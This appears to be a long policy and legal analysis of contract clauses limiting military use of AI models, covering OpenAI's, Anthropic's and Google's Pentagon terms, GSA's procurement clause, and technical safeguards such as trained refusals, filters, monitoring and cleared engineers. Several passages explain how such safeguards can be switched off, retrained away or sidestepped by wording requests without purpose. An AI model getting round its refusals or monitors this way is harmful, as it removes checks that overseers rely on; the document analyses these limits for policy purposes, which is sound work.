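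The published text does not define "autonomous weapons" either. Because the same paragraph cites Directive 3000.09, a court would probably use the Directive's definition, which is unclear about tank formations that scatter. The ban would then not cover semi-autonomous weapons. These include some "fire and forget" homing missiles, as DefenseScoop (2023) noted, so a model could help guide one to its target without breaching the clause.

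The words that follow further limit the ban to "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppliers usually write restrictions to rule out uses the law allows, but this one covers only what another rule already forbids, though it may give OpenAI a contractual remedy.

### Human judgment and human control

The Department of Defense asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Directive, the most obvious rule that might require human control.

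A commander who decides when and where to release a weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody can call it back. Control ordinarily means a person can still steer or stop the weapon. Since the Directive lets officials approve autonomous weapons, it can hardly require a person to control each attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story from June 2026, notes that the American standard falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. If OpenAI's clause uses "human control" in the campaigners' sense, the Directive never requires it, and the ban may never take effect.

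A court might still give the clause some effect, as judges generally prefer to do with contract terms. The Directive contains duties that resemble control. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. The Department's ethical principles for AI, which the Directive repeats, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If these duties count as human control, the clause would stop a model from directing a weapon that had no off switch, but would still let it choose the targets of a weapon that had one.

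The clause also bars the system from taking over "other high-stakes decisions", but again only those that already need a person's approval "under the same authorities". Its last sentence requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" under the 2023 Directive. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of existing policy that creates no duty under the contract. Even if it does create a duty, that duty concerns testing, and the published sentence leaves out the Directive's other main safeguard, review by senior officials.

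Other lawyers came to similar conclusions. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, told Howard and Versweyveld that the only real limits on the Department were the law and its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who called the extra wording "window dressing". Carson is not neutral, because Anthropic helps fund a political group he co-founded, but the employee's remark went against their own company's interests.

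### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI presents the clause as one of several protections. The others are filters and monitoring that the company controls, a cloud-only deployment that keeps its models off drones, engineers and safety researchers with security clearances who work alongside the government, and existing law. Given all of these, the company says it is confident that the Department cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons.

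It is reasonable to count filters as part of the protection, because a loosely worded clause does less harm if the model would refuse the request anyway. But a developer's right to build those filters may depend on the contract. thezvi reports that Anthropic and the Department fought over wording partly because both believed that "all lawful use" language would make it unlawful for a developer to build filters that deliberately refuse lawful requests. thezvi concedes that this belief may be mistaken. If it is correct, OpenAI needs a sentence in its contract that gives it the right to refuse. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the clauses it has published do not include that sentence.

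In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national-security work that state more openly what it will accept. The company does not support systems that select and attack targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". Under the principles, appropriate judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the duration and the area. Systems that automate much of the targeting process need "heightened scrutiny", and the company will consider whether a reviewer has enough time and understanding to intervene. The February clause does not address whether a reviewer can intervene in practice, for example when an officer approves forty strikes in a minute.

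These principles give a clearer test than the contract and allow more than the public red line. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced the principles and applies them to the company's existing work with the Department. It still describes the contract as allowing "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", leaving out the condition about human control. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed this flat ban to the July principles, which contain no such ban. Readers who relied on these summaries would think the restriction much stricter than its text.

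A single adverb can have a similar effect in the surveillance wording. Since 2 March, OpenAI's contract has provided that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". American agencies consider it lawful to gather Americans' data while pursuing foreigners, which they call "incidental collection". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". But in remarks that thezvi quotes, Carson thought the new language was an improvement if the Department applied it in good faith, because it also covers data that agencies buy from brokers.

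### Can the contract freeze the policy?

OpenAI also says that the Department cannot loosen the restriction by changing its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". When a user on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Mulligan replied that the company had intended it to mean the law at signing.

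The Department has already begun to change its rules. The White House had given it until September to update the Directive, and no new text appears to be public. NDTV reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine describes future warfare and does not authorise any particular weapon. But if OpenAI's clause follows Department policy as it changes, the Department can relax it by revising a document that the public may never see.

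Howard and Versweyveld argue that the clause does follow current policy. Nothing in the published text fixes the law at the date of signing. Parties who want that effect use a "freezing" or "stabilization" clause, found mainly in international investment agreements. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law on the day of signing. Experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in an American government contract, though the two acknowledge that OpenAI may have agreed to one without publishing it.

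They also rely on several Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free passes for life in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished it. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Court held that this included later statutes.

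*Mottley* does not fit OpenAI's situation well, because the new law in that case forbade what the contract had promised. OpenAI's worry is that a new policy will permit a use the contract was meant to prevent. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, so a specific promise not to pursue a use could still bind the Department even if Congress later legalised that use.

*Winstar* is more useful, because its wording resembles "consistent with applicable law". But the savings banks won, and the Court held the government liable for breaking its specific promises about accounting, even though Congress remained free to change the law. A specific promise from the Pentagon might therefore be worth money to OpenAI, but it would be less likely to stop the Department from using the model. Howard and Versweyveld point to a further obstacle. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government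 is not liable when its "public and general" acts disrupt its own contracts. A change to internal weapons policy is arguably less general than a statute, so the doctrine might not excuse a breach caused by one.

OpenAI's best textual argument that the contract preserves the 2023 version of the Directive is the date in "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". The parties had little reason to include a date unless they meant that version, and thezvi, who is otherwise sceptical of OpenAI's claim, accepts that this sentence might preserve it. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing, not in the condition about human control. Even if the contract preserved the whole 2023 Directive, that text requires human judgment rather than human control.

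### One drone attack under each text

A commander marks a zone ten kilometres across on a map and approves attacks inside it. Twenty drones fly in. An AI model uses their camera images to decide which vehicles belong to the enemy, then sends drones to strike them without anyone seeing the targets first.

Under the Directive, these drones are an autonomous weapon system because the commander has selected a place and not a specific target group. Just Security suggests that even an order to attack "any armored vehicle" in the zone might be too broad to count as selecting a specific target group. The Department could still use the drones if senior officials had approved them.

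In a variant, the commander picks the target and speaks an order, such as "send two drones to the truck at the north end of the bridge". A model in a data centre only turns the order into commands the drones can follow. The Pentagon's prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms shows that this use is realistic.

| Text | The model chooses targets in an approved zone | A cloud model turns spoken orders into drone commands |
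|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two exceptions | Probably barred | Allowed if the speaker picks the target |
| OpenAI's public red line | Barred | Unclear |
| OpenAI's February clause | Probably allowed after testing | Allowed |
| OpenAI's July principles | Barred as described; possibly allowed if the commander also limits target types and time | Probably allowed, with closer scrutiny |
| Google's reported clause | Unclear | Probably allowed |

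Anthropic's exceptions probably bar the zone attack, because a machine chooses every target. The Department could reply that the commander's approval keeps a person involved, so the weapon is not "fully" autonomous. That argument has some chance because the term is not defined. The exceptions more likely allow the spoken order, since a person chose the truck. Anthropic reportedly bid for the voice-control prize, which suggests that it saw no conflict with its weapons limit.

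OpenAI's February clause leads to nearly the opposite result from its public red line. A commander who approves a zone has exercised judgment, and the Directive does not require control over each strike, so the clause would probably allow the attack once the drones had passed testing. OpenAI would answer that its models cannot run on the drones, but a model in a data centre could still choose the targets if the radio link held. The spoken order satisfies the clause because the model does not act "independently". The order might still breach the red line, which does not include that word, because a model that sends commands to an autonomous drone could be said to "direct" it.

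Whether the July principles allow the use depends on what the commander decided. Specifying a zone is not enough, since the principles also call for limits on the type of target and on duration. If the order covered only armoured vehicles for the next two hours, OpenAI might approve the use after a review. Because the company decides, the principles are more flexible than a contract term but less certain for the customer.

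Google's clause explicitly covers the zone attack, since the model selects the targets. Whether the clause allows the attack depends on whether approving a zone counts as "appropriate human oversight and control". The word "control" suggests that it does not, but Google has no veto over lawful operations under the agreement, so the Department would in practice decide. For the spoken order, the person who picks the truck probably supplies enough control. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew from the voice-control challenge in February after an internal ethics review, so the review kept Google out of a use that its contract would probably permit two months later.

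The variant becomes harder to judge when the order is vague. If the commander says "hit the trucks by the bridge" and there are two groups of trucks, the model has to choose one, so it is selecting targets even if nobody meant it to. If the order is "search the valley and destroy any launchers", the model may only translate while the drones' own software selects the targets. Anthropic's and Google's wording leaves it unclear whether a translator in that chain is part of an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's clause probably allows it, again because of the word "independently".

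### What a usable clause needs

A clause should define the forbidden act rather than rely on a label such as "autonomous weapon". For example, it could bar the model from choosing the person, vehicle or building that a weapon attacks unless an operator has individually identified that target. This would prohibit the zone attack and allow the order about the truck. It would also prohibit some missile defence, so the parties would need an exception. They could borrow one from the Directive, which exempts certain supervised systems from senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks and aim only at equipment. Definitions matter for surveillance too. Carson warned that government lawyers could read "surveillance" in the narrow sense of the foreign-intelligence statute and conclude that analysing purchased location records is not surveillance.

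The clause also needs a trigger, an event that brings the ban into force and that both sides can recognise. OpenAI's trigger is a requirement in some other rule, so a lawyer has to search the Department's policies to find out whether the ban applies. A better trigger would be an event inside the system, such as the model passing a target to a weapon without an operator's confirmation. For spoken orders, the model could read back the target as it understood it, and the clause would apply if the drone left before the commander confirmed.

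When the parties disagree about what the words mean, the published texts mostly leave the decision to the Department. Altman told OpenAI's staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) similarly leaves decisions about whether government conduct is lawful to authorised agencies and oversight bodies. A supplier could reasonably accept that and still ask for the contract to name someone to decide the technical question of whether the model selected a target, such as a Pentagon testing office or an independent expert with a security clearance. That office or expert should rule on a type of use before the military adopts it, which would avoid the need for a telephone call during an attack, something the Pentagon objects to.

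A ban is hard to enforce if nobody can show that the customer broke it. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts to Claude. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it "independently verify" that the Department respects its red lines. But under the August initiative on government oversight, OpenAI will help official reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind AI-assisted decisions, while the evidence and findings stay with authorised officials. A supplier under such an arrangement might never learn of a breach. The clause should therefore specify which records the system keeps (such as each target the model proposed and who confirmed it), how long the customer must store them, and which cleared person may inspect them for the supplier.

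The remedy should be proportionate to the breach. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, as with any contract. Termination is a drastic response to the misuse of a single drone, and a supplier may hesitate to use it against its largest customer. A clause could provide for smaller steps first, such as suspending one use, correcting the software and testing it again. Money is a poor remedy when the breach causes a wrongful death, since it would go to the supplier and not to the victim's family.

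The restriction also needs a date or a test for review. If a supplier objects only because its model is unreliable, the clause should name the test the model must pass to end the ban. A starting point is the Directive's requirement that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A supplier that objects because oversight is missing would name the institution or law it is waiting for. The parties could meet every year, and they should agree in advance whether the ban continues or lapses if they cannot settle on new terms. Otherwise, the side already running the model will probably keep using it as it sees fit.

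## Getting the restriction into a government contract

OpenAI has published the text of its weapons clause but has not said what kind of contract contains it. As Tillipman notes, the company called the arrangement an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying the rules that govern it. Those rules determine whether a supplier may stop work when the customer ignores a restriction, who hears the supplier's complaint and what remedies it can obtain.

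### Ordinary procurement contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for American government purchasing, supplies standard clauses for most contracts, and the Pentagon adds a supplement. A contractor that believes the government has broken a term files a claim with the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, and can appeal if the officer rejects it. In the meantime it usually has to keep working. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that a federal statute lets agencies demand this, and that the Pentagon's supplement requires a disputes clause under which the contractor must "proceed diligently" until the dispute ends and comply with the officer's decisions. Commercial contracts seldom contain such a term.

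Suppose a contract of this kind forbids the military to let the developer's model choose targets, and the developer learns that a unit has done so. The developer can file a claim, but if it cuts off the model before the claim is decided, it may itself be in material breach. If it wins, it will probably receive only money. The clause is still useful, because a formal claim brings the complaint to government lawyers, and some officials will change what they are doing to avoid a claim.

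A developer can improve its position by defining the work narrowly. If the contract covers only summarising intelligence reports, the developer can decline to support targeting without refusing to perform, because targeting is not part of the work. This protection is limited, because the contracting officer may decide that the work does include targeting, and the developer must then comply while it appeals.

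More than 3,000 Google employees asked the chief executive to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in drone footage, and management declined. The contract is not public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel it. Stopping work would also have damaged Google's record, because contracting officers report on each contractor's performance at least once a year and other officials consult those reports when they award new work.

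Google kept working and later declined to seek follow-on contracts. It then won other defence work, including a project to detect corrosion on Navy ships. The case suggests that a supplier has the most freedom before it signs and when the contract ends, so it has good reason to prefer short contracts for uses it has doubts about. After the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, it is less clear that a supplier could leave today with so little harm to its business.

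### Termination for convenience

The government can end an ordinary contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. This right, called termination for convenience, exists because a government's needs change, for example when a war ends. The contractor normally recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The contractor has no matching right to end the contract.

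A restriction in such a contract therefore lasts only while the Department would rather have the restricted product than do without it. That may not trouble a supplier that only wants to keep its own model out of weapons, since termination also ends the Department's use of the model. But a supplier that hoped to influence how the military uses AI loses that influence if the contract is terminated, and the Department can give the work to a competitor with looser terms.

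Some suppliers also negotiate a right to terminate, but Tillipman points out that this does nothing to stop a forbidden use while the contract is running.

### Other transaction agreements

Anthropic's July 2025 award was a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, which falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs ordinary procurement contracts. The Pentagon uses such agreements partly to attract companies that dislike its usual rules. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They tended to see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and they preferred agreements that were flexible, negotiated and quick to award.

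The Contract Disputes Act, which sets the procedure for claims under ordinary contracts, does not apply to these agreements. The parties may copy its procedures, invent their own or include none. Tillipman explains that they have rights to terminate, bring a dispute and obtain a remedy only if they wrote those rights into the agreement.

This could suit a developer that bargains well. The developer could obtain the right to suspend a single use and the expert with a security clearance that a usable clause needs, neither of which an ordinary contract would be likely to provide. It could also settle which term prevails if a filter blocks a request that "any lawful use" would allow. Tillipman regards that conflict as unresolved in the current deals.

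A developer that negotiates in a hurry may get a restriction without a procedure for enforcing it. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their deal in a few days, and Altman later called it "rushed". If the deal is an other transaction agreement, the value of its weapons clause depends heavily on dispute terms that neither side has published.

The freedom to negotiate also helps the stronger party more. Once the Department treats "any lawful use" as the starting point, a supplier has to justify every exception and defend it again when it gets in the way of an operation. Anthropic could not keep its two exceptions even when Claude had no rival on the classified networks, and a company with rivals there has less leverage.

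### From Anthropic through Palantir to a military user

Anthropic's prototype agreement did not necessarily govern the most sensitive use of Claude. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude was proposing targets for the campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, under a separate arrangement. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare had to be carried through several sets of terms to apply to an officer using that system.

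The ban began in Anthropic's usage policy, which the company's platform partners had accepted. Their full agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether Palantir promised only to follow the policy itself or also to impose it on its customers. If Palantir promised only to follow the policy, it could have left its customers free of the ban without breaching its agreement.

The next set of terms is Palantir's contract with the Pentagon. If Palantir copied the ban into it, the Pentagon made its promise to Palantir. Anthropic is not a party to that contract and ordinarily could not enforce it, so it would have to persuade Palantir to bring a claim against its own customer. If Palantir left the ban out, the Pentagon made no such promise, and Anthropic could complain only to Palantir. Palantir would be in a worse position if its government contract allowed any lawful use while its agreement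 with Anthropic did not. It would have sold a permission it never had, and would have to break one agreement or the other as soon as the Pentagon relied on that permission.

An officer using an AI system has probably never read the Pentagon's contract for it, so someone in the command has to turn any ban in that contract into an instruction, a training slide or a software setting. Otherwise, the officer could break the restriction without knowing it exists.

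Michael's account suggests that some restrictions did get into government agreements. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports on a March 2026 speech in which he described reviewing the terms for AI models that sensitive commands already used. He found dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. One, he said, would have prevented staff from planning an operation that might lead to explosions. He also said that if an operator violated the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation."

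Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Department's classified systems at the time of his review. His account is the best argument for a uniform rule, because officers planning an air campaign can't be expected to know which company's model each program uses and what that company forbids. A restriction on planning would also be far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic later defended. But nobody has published the agreements he reviewed, so it is impossible to tell how typical his examples were. The Department or its contractors had also signed those agreements. The fear of a sudden stop is hard to reconcile with the district court's finding that Anthropic could not interrupt Claude Gov, although the risk may differ if an integrator can switch the model off.

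The government can send its own terms down the same path much more easily. On 9 July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors that they had to remove "all products and services provided by Anthropic", according to memos obtained by Breaking Defense (2026). The contractors had to search their systems for any use of Anthropic's products, report back by 1 August and finish the removal by 1 September, four weeks before a deadline for the whole Department. The laboratory could demand this because it was the customer, and each contractor could in turn press its own suppliers. A developer at the far end of that path can instruct only the integrator.

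### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" memo

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, set out the Pentagon's general response to supplier restrictions. It gave the Department's acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Department buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). The Department had already demanded similar terms from Anthropic the previous autumn, and the memo extended that demand to all its AI suppliers.

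A separate sentence requires the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This requirement probably matters more than the contract wording. Tillipman reads it as covering filters and trained refusals as well as written terms. Under that reading, a supplier could sign the standard clause and still lose the sale because its model declines too many requests. The requirement covers only constraints on lawful applications, so it would not rule out a filter that blocked only illegal requests, if such a filter could be built.

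The 180 days ended on 8 July 2026, and no public clause or announcement appears to show whether the Department met the deadline. The OpenAI and Google agreements contain equivalent wording, but both companies signed months before the deadline, and two negotiated deals do not show that every contract for AI services now has the clause. The instruction may also not cover every deal, because an other transaction agreement is not a procurement contract in strict legal usage, though the Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests that it would not accept that as an excuse.

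Other parts of the memo affect restrictions less directly. Hegseth ordered deliveries fast enough to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. This would leave suppliers little time to retest a model's reliability before each military release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. If the board waived a policy on human control for one programme, the Department could argue that OpenAI's clause, which depends on such policies, no longer applied there.

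Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A supplier that restricts its model's use in weapons because the model is unreliable has made the opposite judgment, so the two sides disagree about the risks as well as about who should decide.

The Department wanted to be free of its suppliers before this administration, for practical reasons. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that found the Army and Air Force could not change their maintenance plans for some systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they lacked rights to the makers' technical data. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help contracting officers obtain the rights needed to modify and upgrade AI systems, sometimes without the original developer. The right to repair an aircraft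 does not include the right to use it for every purpose, but the two are hard to separate for an AI model because someone allowed to retrain it can also train away its refusals.

### The civilian clause and its ban on refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole federal government, tried to apply a similar rule outside the Pentagon. It released a first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

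GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require a developer to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training sets. The ban would therefore have applied most clearly to filters and instructions outside the model. If the developer had trained the model itself to refuse, the refusal would apparently have broken the rule, but the developer would not have had to retrain the model to fix it. The parties could also agree to revise the paragraph for a particular order, so an agency that wanted a restricted model could have bought one.

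GSA made the company that signed the contract responsible for compliance by all of its suppliers. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to guarantee that its AI provider followed the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model under a standard online agreement it could not negotiate. Few small firms could keep that guarantee without changing provider, so the clause would have put pressure on developers through their customers.

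Suppliers objected to the breadth of the licence and to a ban on foreign components, among other things. GSA postponed the clause and published a revision on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that the revision dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also reports.

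GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and it took effect for new solicitations on 19 October. According to comparisons published by law firms, the final text does not restore the ban on refusals. The table shows how the terms affecting supplier restrictions changed.

| Term | March draft | June revision | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
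| Refusals based on supplier policy | The system must not refuse | GSA removed the ban | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with the supplier's commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Companies further down the chain | The contractor answers for every AI provider | Four defined roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
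| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

A supplier's usage policy can still apply alongside the final clause, but only where the two don't conflict. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements, which had been one of industry's main complaints. A policy that bans weapons work probably doesn't conflict with an order for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. If an agency ordered work that the policy forbids, the supplier would do better to decline the order than to accept it and rely on its policy afterwards.

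FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural limits. Suppliers have lost some control in exchange for the removal of the ban, since the government may now suspend use at any time.

The final rule for passing terms down the chain requires a subcontractor to accept the clause if it works on the AI system and handles government data. A developer that gives its model to an integrator and never sees what the government types into it may fall outside the requirement. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that the main contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model. GSA designed the rule to pass the government's conditions down to suppliers, and it includes no equivalent way to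 pass a developer's conditions up to the agency.

Companies at different points in the supply chain had different reasons to object. Palantir, which depends on other companies' models, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final text a significant improvement. GSA adopted the text as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it can take effect before formal rulemaking. The ban on refusals could in principle return in that later rulemaking.

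### The October 2026 guidance

On 20 October the Pentagon's contracting-policy office issued templates for buying language models. They implement President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes standard wording for tender documents and contracts, which each part of the Department may adapt to the risk of a purchase. Accounts of the guidance do not mention "any lawful use" wording, so the standard wording does not seem to be the clause that Hegseth ordered in January.

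Under the Department's contract requirements for "unbiased" AI, contractors may have to hand over their acceptable use policies, and officials may ask about safeguards and content moderation, MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports. Officials who read those policies before signing would be less likely to be surprised, as Michael was. They could also reject a supplier whose policy they dislike, in line with the January memo. The Pentagon expects to learn less from companies further from the original developer, which is a problem for software that arrives through an integrator.

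Contractors will have 15 business days to answer a written notice that an output appears to break the neutrality rules. The guidance, which also covers subcontractors, treats compliance as a material contract term, so the Department could act against a supplier that fails to correct a violation. A model's refusal to rank targets is not obviously an ideological position, but an official could argue that it is, particularly because Hegseth's memo dealt with "ideological tuning" and usage limits in the same paragraph.

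The guidance may have little force for weapons. The White House instructions behind it exclude national security systems, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out. Classified targeting software would probably fall under that exception, but a command could still choose to use the templates.

### Israel's Nimbus contract

Israel has reportedly gone further than the Pentagon by restricting its suppliers' ability to act on a breach. In 2021 Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to provide cloud computing to Israeli government bodies, including the military. In October 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service, and imposes financial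 penalties if they do.

Google has said that its acceptable use policy applies to the Israeli ministries that use its cloud. That is compatible with the reported terms, under which Google would have to keep the service running even if it established that a ministry or a military unit had used the cloud for something the policy forbids.

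## Building safeguards into the system and checking how it is used

Google's reported terms with Israel would stop the company from acting on a breach it had found, but most suppliers of military AI have little chance of finding a breach at all. They can try to build the restriction into the product, so that a forbidden request fails even if nobody notices it, and they can try to check how the customer uses the product. Both depend heavily on who runs the computers, and developers seldom run those on military networks.

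### Refusals trained into the model

Developers train models to refuse some requests, partly by rewarding refusals during training. The tendency to refuse is part of the model's weights, so it remains even when the model runs on a classified network with no connection to the developer. Customers ordinarily have no setting that turns it off, but the developer, or anyone else who has the weights and can retrain them, can weaken it by training another version.

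A model can be trained to refuse requests that look forbidden. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined a reporter's request to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). This training works much less well when the request doesn't state its purpose. If someone asks a model to sort forty vehicles by their distance from a bridge, the list might be for a traffic survey or an air strike. Bans on autonomous weapons are especially hard to train into a model because they depend on whether a person will approve the attack afterwards, which the model usually can't find out.

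Military versions also refuse less by design. The court's March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* notes that Claude Gov has different safeguards from the civilian models and can, for example, analyse documents marked "Top Secret". According to thezvi, it still refuses some requests, and Anthropic did not supply a model trained simply to comply. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. This is the company's own account, but the government did not dispute it, and it suggests that a model can keep some refusals without hindering most military work.

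Training restrictions into the model is the most durable technical safeguard, but it is now legally risky. In September, the appeals court in Washington held that training restrictions into Claude counts as "manipulating" it (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

### Filters and monitoring

A filter is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks them or flags them for review. OpenAI calls its filters classifiers. A developer can change a filter much faster than it can retrain a model, and a filter can look for patterns across many requests. For example, forty questions about one person's movements might add up to surveillance even though each question is harmless. But whoever administers the servers can normally turn a filter off.

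When breaches are rare, even an accurate filter can select far more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose a command sends a model a million requests in a month, and 100 of them break a restriction. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly selects 1 per cent of the others will select about 10,100, of which 95 are breaches. If it blocks what it selects, it stops about 10,000 legitimate requests, possibly during an operation. If it only flags them, someone has to read about 10,100 records to find the 95, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance and permission to know about the operations involved.

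Claude Gov has a weak version of this layer. It only records risk scores, and Anthropic cannot read them. The scores could be useful if the Department or its contractor reviewed them, but nothing in the court's account indicates that anyone does. In March, thezvi wrote that Claude Gov's filters could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court's later findings, which the government did not contest, contradict both points and are the better evidence.

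If OpenAI controls and updates its own filters, as it says, it has a protection that Anthropic lacked. On a classified network, the filter would have to run inside the network, each update would have to pass the network's security checks, and cleared OpenAI staff could see what it flagged only if the government let them. The White House's June memorandum against supplier control also puts this arrangement at risk.

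### Where the model runs and who updates it

With cloud-only access, the customer sends requests to a model on remote servers and never receives a copy. This stops anyone from installing the model on a drone, and whoever runs the servers can cut off access. On a classified network, the "cloud" is a set of servers inside a closed system that the developer may not control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends once it has supplied the model to the Department or its main contractor. OpenAI's statement leaves out who owns and administers the servers its models run on, which makes its claim to control the filters hard to assess.

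Developers can also influence a system by controlling its updates, though more slowly. Anthropic cannot patch a delivered Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and replace the old one. Before each replacement, the cloud providers and the Department run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the new model tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and only responds to requests and feedback.

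A developer that wanted to tighten a restriction could therefore do so only in the next version, and the Department could reject that version and keep the old one. The developer's remaining option is to withhold the next version. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models makes that option more powerful, because a command that stops receiving updates will soon have an outdated model.

The Department said in court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivery to fit the company's own judgments. Testing is the obvious protection, and the district court noted that the Department's record contained no explanation of why testing would not be enough. A partial explanation is that any set of tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Claude carried no more of this risk than any other model whose inner workings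 nobody can fully inspect, so if the argument justifies distrust of Anthropic, it equally justifies distrust of OpenAI and Google.

### Company engineers with security clearances

OpenAI also relies on its cleared engineers and safety researchers. A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

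An engineer at a command can notice things that no filter can detect, such as a new connection between the model and a weapon system, or officers who approve everything on the screen. Engineers are also the only safeguard that lets a supplier directly see a classified network. But they have considerable limits as inspectors. Their job under the amendment is to help government staff install and use the system, so they would have to report people they work with. The government grants their clearances and can end their access. They also may not be allowed to tell their own managers what they saw, so the company could be unable to act on a breach that one of its employees knows about.

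Clearances also take time. Anthropic waited 18 months for the vetting that allowed it to support Top Secret work, so a supplier that plans to depend on this layer has to start the process well before its first sale.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

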